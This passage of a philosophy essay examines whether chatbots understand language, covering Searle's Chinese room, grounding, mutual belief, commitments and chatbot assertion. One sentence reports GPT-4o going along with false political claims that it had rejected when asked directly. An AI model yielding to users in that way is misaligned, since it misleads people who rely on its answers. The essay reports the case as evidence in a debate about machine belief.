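| Its states are about things in the world | A brain cell that detects edges | Semantic |
| Its words mean something in a public language | A sign that reads "Wet floor" | Societal, if the question is what the system itself means by them |
| It understands its partner | A waiter who speaks none of a customer's language but sees her point at the soup | Communicative |
| It is conscious | A newborn baby | Neither, at least directly |

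The third claim probably depends on semantic grounding too. If nothing in the chatbot is about mugs, it can't have understood that the woman wants one, no matter how well it times its questions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for the first claim and a version of the second, but deny that content brings understanding or consciousness. They could therefore agree with Wolfgang Stegemann, who objects in a comment on their post that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it.

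Floridi and colleagues trace a model's apparent grasp of meaning to human experience and advise against attributing any understanding to such systems. But people can understand words they borrowed from others, such as "uranium".

### Searle's room

The best-known argument that a program can't understand language is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was responding to work at Yale by Roger Schank, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

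Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which characters to send out when he receives others. He knows no Chinese, and the rules identify the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending him stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's answers, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Since he does everything that a computer following the same rules would do, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

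Even if Searle's argument works, it shows only that running a program is not enough by itself to make a computer understand. Searle thinks that brains are machines that understand, and he allows that people might one day build a machine with the same causal powers as a brain.

Many critics reply that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

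Searle's answer assumes that if anyone in his head understood Chinese, he would know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an objection. Suppose someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers come from the program and needn't match Searle's height or what he ate. If the program has created someone who understands Chinese, that person isn't Searle, so Searle's ignorance leaves open whether anyone understands.

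Current chatbots raise a similar question about who or what would do the understanding, because many combine a language model with stored memories and tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any content would belong to the model, to one component or to the whole system.

### Giving the room a camera

Searle's critics imagine putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, an argument he calls the *robot reply*. The robot could then look at hamburgers and pick them up, much as a child does when learning what "hamburger" means. This amounts to adding sensorimotor grounding.

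Searle adapts his room to include the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some that he sends out move its arms, though nobody has told him so. He has more shapes to match, but he understands no more than before. He adds that his critics have conceded that a program alone is not enough, because they now also require a connection to the outside world.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped develop the theory that Searle was attacking, thought this answer was too hasty. Searle describes one connection between symbols and the world, which runs through a man who doesn't know what he is doing. Even if that connection is the wrong kind, another may be the right kind. This objection is fair, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

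Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that a machine's internal state has content when training selected its connection to the world because that connection carried useful information. If engineers revised the rulebook every time the robot dropped a hamburger, and kept the rules that worked, some of the marks in the man's notes might come to be about hamburgers, but he would still understand no Chinese. The robot case therefore gives little reason to doubt that a machine's states can have content, but it illustrates well why content may not be enough for understanding.

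The philosopher Tim Crane suspected that Searle would soon work out what the symbols meant if he acted among Chinese people. Perhaps he would, but he would be using his own ability to guess what people want, so this wouldn't show that the program had given him any understanding. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Harnad argues that even a robot with grounded symbols might lack the feeling of understanding.

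### Letting the room ask questions

The man in Searle's Chinese room answers questions but never asks any. Suppose his rulebook also includes rules for Traum's grounding acts, and he has trays for recording the state of each discourse unit.

A woman outside the room writes in Chinese that she wants "the blue mug". The man follows a rule, finds two slips that match and sends out a string of characters that means "The one you bought in Lisbon?" She writes back that she means the one from her sister. Following another rule, he crosses out one mark, copies another and moves a counter between trays. When she asks for the blue mug again a week later, the room's reply correctly refers to the one from her sister.

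The man still understands nothing. He doesn't know that he asked a question, and the counters mean as little to him as the characters. A program can carry out the procedures of communicative grounding, so if the original room shows that running a program isn't enough for understanding, this one does too.

The new version gives the critics something more definite to point to. The mistake the woman corrected wasn't the man's, since he had no opinion about which mug she meant. Her correction changed the record in the trays, which made the later answer right. Searle could reply that people also adjust thermostats, and nobody thinks a thermostat set too low has misunderstood them. The critics would then have to show that the record is *about* what the woman wants. That again requires semantic grounding, which the well-timed question doesn't supply.

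The woman outside also has better evidence than before. A list of prepared answers might be enough for a room to answer a few questions about a restaurant, but it would help much less in a long conversation full of misunderstandings. We judge whether other people understand us partly by how they handle misunderstandings, so it seems unfair to ignore the same evidence from a machine.

Searle answers a similar objection by saying that the issue is what we attribute to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He accepts that it would be rational to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved like a person if we knew nothing more about it, but says we would have no reason to once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. On his view, then, good repairs are evidence of understanding, but learning how the system works can cancel that evidence. Someone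 who thinks that a brain's workings would also look mindless in enough detail will not accept that learning about the mechanism cancels the evidence.

Searle's verdict would be the same if the robot had the camera as well, since he reaches it even for a robot that combines several of his critics' proposals and behaves just like a person. The two kinds of grounding together could still improve the robot's performance a great deal, because it could look at the mugs, ask about them and learn from the woman's replies.

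### Can a chatbot share a belief?

Clark and Schaefer's theory adds a difficulty of its own, because it requires both parties to *believe* that the listener has understood. The woman outside the room believes this, but the man doesn't, and it isn't clear who else could. The same difficulty leads to a short argument about chatbots:

1. Something is common ground between a user and a chatbot only if they mutually believe it.
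2. A chatbot has no beliefs.
3. Therefore, a chatbot has no common ground with anyone.

A chatbot without beliefs would lack even the first belief on the infinite list that worries some theorists, so the argument doesn't require the list to be infinite. Bart Geurts's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common ground describes an account by Kent Bach and Robert Harnish that stops after three beliefs.

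One way to resist the argument is to deny its second premise. *Functionalists* hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, for example in responding to evidence and guiding action. Suppose a user tells a chatbot she can't eat nuts. It leaves them out of a recipe, later warns her about marzipan, and drops the restriction when she explains that she was talking about her sister. Some state of the chatbot then plays much of the role that a belief would play in a human cook.

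Searle thinks this attributes beliefs to far too many things. He quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and replies that any theory with this result is false. But a functionalist can require more than a thermostat has. The philosopher Georges Rey described a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, uses language and makes decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world. A text chatbot has some of these abilities, and an agent that carries out tasks has more.

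Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that language models satisfy several theories of mental representation. They found the evidence less conclusive on whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Models can also be inconsistent. GPT-4o, for example, went along with false claims about German parties that it had rejected when asked directly. People do this too, so inconsistency doesn't rule out belief, but it's harder to say what an inconsistent model believes.

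Mutual belief also requires states about the other person's beliefs. An assistant that records which of its proposals the user accepted has a rough version of such states. If it records an ignored proposal as an agreement, it misrepresents what the user believes, though a functionalist could call that a false belief rather than no belief.

The first premise can also be challenged. Stalnaker defined common ground using *acceptance*, which is broader than belief. Accepting something means treating it as true, perhaps only as a working hypothesis. *Common ground: Between formal pragmatics and psycholinguistics* (Rubio-Fernandez and Harris, 2026) similarly defines common ground as information that the participants *treat* as background for their interaction. A chatbot could treat the user's allergy as background by suggesting only recipes without nuts and not asking about it again.

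This reply doesn't help much if acceptance is a state of mind, as Stalnaker thought it was. He also thought that acceptance normally involves belief. Someone who thinks that chatbots have no mental states will say that they can't accept anything either. The reply works better if treating something as true is purely a matter of conduct, but then it is very close to the functionalist's reply.

Even if the argument succeeds, people can communicate without common ground. Geurts imagines someone who picks up an anonymous pamphlet two years after it was written. The reader doesn't know who wrote it, and the writer didn't know who would read it. They probably have no mutual beliefs, yet the pamphlet can tell the reader something. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further, arguing that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from text that means nothing.

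Unlike a pamphlet, a chatbot responds to what its user says. Someone who denies that the chatbot has any common ground with its user still has to explain how its question about Lisbon helped her get the right list.

### Commitments instead of beliefs

Geurts describes another way to reject the first premise, by defining common ground in terms of what speakers are *committed* to. If Fred promises Wilma that he will mow the lawn, he has a commitment to her, whatever he is thinking. If he tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof, he has a commitment to Barney too, because he has vouched for the claim.

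Let C*xy*(*p*) mean that *x* has a commitment to *y* to the truth of *p*. Two speakers *share* a commitment if C*xy*(*p*) and C*yx*(*p*) are both true. Barney may doubt that there was a squirrel, in which case he doesn't share Fred's commitment, but he can still accept that Fred has it. Geurts proposes that this acceptance is always necessary:

If C*xy*(*p*), then C*yx*(C*xy*(*p*)).

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a recipe contains no nuts. On this principle, the chatbot has a commitment to her only if she accepts that it has one. Her acceptance is also a commitment to the chatbot, so the chatbot must accept that commitment too, and so on without end.

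An endless series is less of a problem for acceptances than it was for beliefs, because nobody has to think through the series for it to hold. In the same way, two people who sign a forty-page lease are bound by every clause, including the ones they never read.

Commitment may not require belief in what one says, but it seems to require some grasp of having said it. A liar is committed to a claim she doesn't believe, which looks promising for machines, but she has plenty of other beliefs and knows that she is making a claim. Searle's man, once he has memorised the rules, might walk into a shop and say in Chinese that he will pay on Friday. The shopkeeper would expect her money, but if she learned that he had no idea what he had said, she would probably conclude that he had never promised anything.

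Geurts suspects that theories based on commitments and theories based on beliefs will turn out to be complementary, and that people who are mutually committed to something usually also believe it, within practical limits. If so, a chatbot with commitments but no beliefs would be a very unusual conversational partner.

### Holding a chatbot to its word

Geurts distinguishes *discursive* commitments, which concern what a speaker goes on to say, from *non-discursive* ones, which concern what she does. Fred's promise to mow the lawn gives him both. He has to mow it, and he mustn't say or imply that he won't.

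Chatbots can do fairly well with the discursive kind. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, say we expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain her reasons, avoid contradicting it straight away, and withdraw it if it proves unsupported. They think advanced chatbots meet these expectations to an impressive degree. If the user points out that the "nut-free" recipe uses marzipan, the chatbot can admit the mistake and suggest something else.

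A system that responds to corrections may still not be answerable for what it said. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think some models trained for accuracy may meet the first requirement, but that these models fail the second.

Butlin and Viebahn use "sanction" to mean a loss of credibility. As Williams and Bayne explain this view, a sanction requires that other people keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and training on people's judgements may make the chatbot sensitive to them. But Butlin and Viebahn doubt that current chatbots have any interests that a loss of credibility could harm.

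They illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself, so it is sensitive to people's opinion of its readings, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

One could object that some people make assertions without caring whether anyone believes them. A man who is leaving town for good can lie to a stranger without worrying about his reputation. But he is still the kind of being that could suffer from being distrusted. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, for anything to be bad for it. This brings the fourth claim, about consciousness, back into an account that seemed to avoid it.

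Other people can take responsibility for what a machine says. If an airline's chatbot wrongly offers a customer a refund, she can complain to the airline. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. The philosopher Philip Nickel had earlier compared a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour, because the request she voices is his.

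The comparison works well for the airline, which put the chatbot there to speak for it. It works less well for a general chatbot's remark about marzipan, because nobody at the company that developed it decided to tell the user anything about her recipe. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* makes the related objection that we have to attribute responsibility for such remarks to the chatbot itself to make sense of our interaction with it. If it says that a recipe is safe and later that it isn't, the user will say that the chatbot contradicted itself, not that its developer did. We must therefore either broaden our notion of responsibility or conclude that chatbots don't really speak.

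These positions can be combined fairly easily. If a shop assistant wrongly tells a customer that a product is waterproof, she can get a refund from the shop. In the record of who said what, the claim belongs to the assistant, although the shop pays the refund. A chatbot's claims can be recorded as its own in the same way. But the assistant can also feel embarrassed or lose his job, and there may be nothing comparable for the chatbot.

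Forgetting a commitment doesn't by itself cancel it. A person who forgets a promise is still bound by it, and a friend can remind her. A user can likewise paste an old conversation into a new session, and the chatbot may then keep to what it said. But the user may be talking to a newer model that has replaced the one that made the commitment, and whether the two count as one speaker is partly up to the company that runs them.

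Forgetting matters most for non-discursive commitments. An assistant that agrees to decline sales pitches has to do so weeks later, when the user may not be there to remind it. If it has no record of the agreement, the user can't rely on it, and there is little point in saying that it promised her anything. A reliable record would fix this, though the assistant would still have nothing to lose by breaking the agreement. The commitment view therefore supports a modest kind of common ground between people and machines, in which both act on a shared record and people are responsible for the failures. COREF couldn't have shared even this kind of common ground, since it ignored the user's statement that there was no square.

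Some philosophers would say that all of this is pretence. Clark argues in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that people treat an artificial agent as a character they know isn't real, and try to build common ground that fits the pretence. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) also compares talking with chatbots to make-believe. This view explains how a person can chat with a machine without believing that anyone is there. It is less convincing when an assistant books her a flight on the wrong day, because the meeting she misses is real. A defender could answer that make-believe can involve real things, as when children playing shop use real money, but the children know which parts of the game are real, and a user may not.

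Moral status enters this debate mainly through an argument about respect. People who converse cooperatively respect each other, and we owe respect to those who respect us. We don't owe respect to language models, the argument goes, so they aren't cooperative partners and can't make assertions. The argument depends heavily on the premise that we owe them no respect. Someone already convinced that a chatbot was a cooperative partner could accept the rest of the argument and conclude that we do owe it respect.

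### Understanding as a matter of degree

On a deflationary view, "understanding" is just a name for a set of abilities, which a system can have to different degrees. They include recognising what words refer to, drawing sensible conclusions, noticing ambiguity, repairing mistakes and keeping to what was agreed. On this view, once we know how well a chatbot does each of these, there is no further fact about whether it understands. We already talk about understanding as a matter of degree when we say that toddlers and dogs understand some of what we tell them.

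Searle knew this sort of answer and wasn't persuaded. He agrees that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands English fully, French less well and German worse still. But he understands no Chinese at all, and he thinks the computer's understanding of every language is likewise "zero".

A deflationist can ask what the room completely lacks, since it has many of the abilities associated with understanding. The likely answer is conscious experience, which Searle connected more closely with understanding in later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that challenges this connection. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. Followers of Wittgenstein would say that the experience is irrelevant if you consistently respond correctly, because people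 taught you the language by attending to your responses. If they are right, a system's lack of experience wouldn't show that it fails to understand.

The deflationist has to accept that Searle's room, taken as a whole, understands a good deal of Chinese. Searle thinks the same reasoning would imply that his stomach understands things, because we can describe digestion as information processing. That seems unfair to the deflationist, who is counting particular abilities that a stomach lacks, such as responding to correction after a mistake about a mug.

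The same approach could apply to assertion. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion by whether they define it through norms, effects, causes or commitments, and suggests setting aside what is specific to humans until some version fits machines. Williams and Bayne are doubtful, since someone would have to work out the new theory and then show that it was better than the existing ones on grounds that both sides accept.

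They prefer to say that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, an idea they take from how children learn to assert things. A toddler who says "doggy gone" is doing something like making a claim, though her parents won't hold her to it as they would an adult. This seems a fair description of chatbots, except that the toddler will probably grow into a full participant who cares whether people believe her, while a chatbot might get far more accurate without ever becoming one.

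A hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients mostly needs the deflationist's list. It should find out whether the chatbot confuses two drugs, and whether it asks when a patient's description could fit either. A man who talks to a companion chatbot every night and wonders whether it understands him may want to know something else, such as whether it has a mind at all. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about these systems to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. The hospital could therefore learn a great deal from better test results, but those results might not answer Searle's objection or the man's question.
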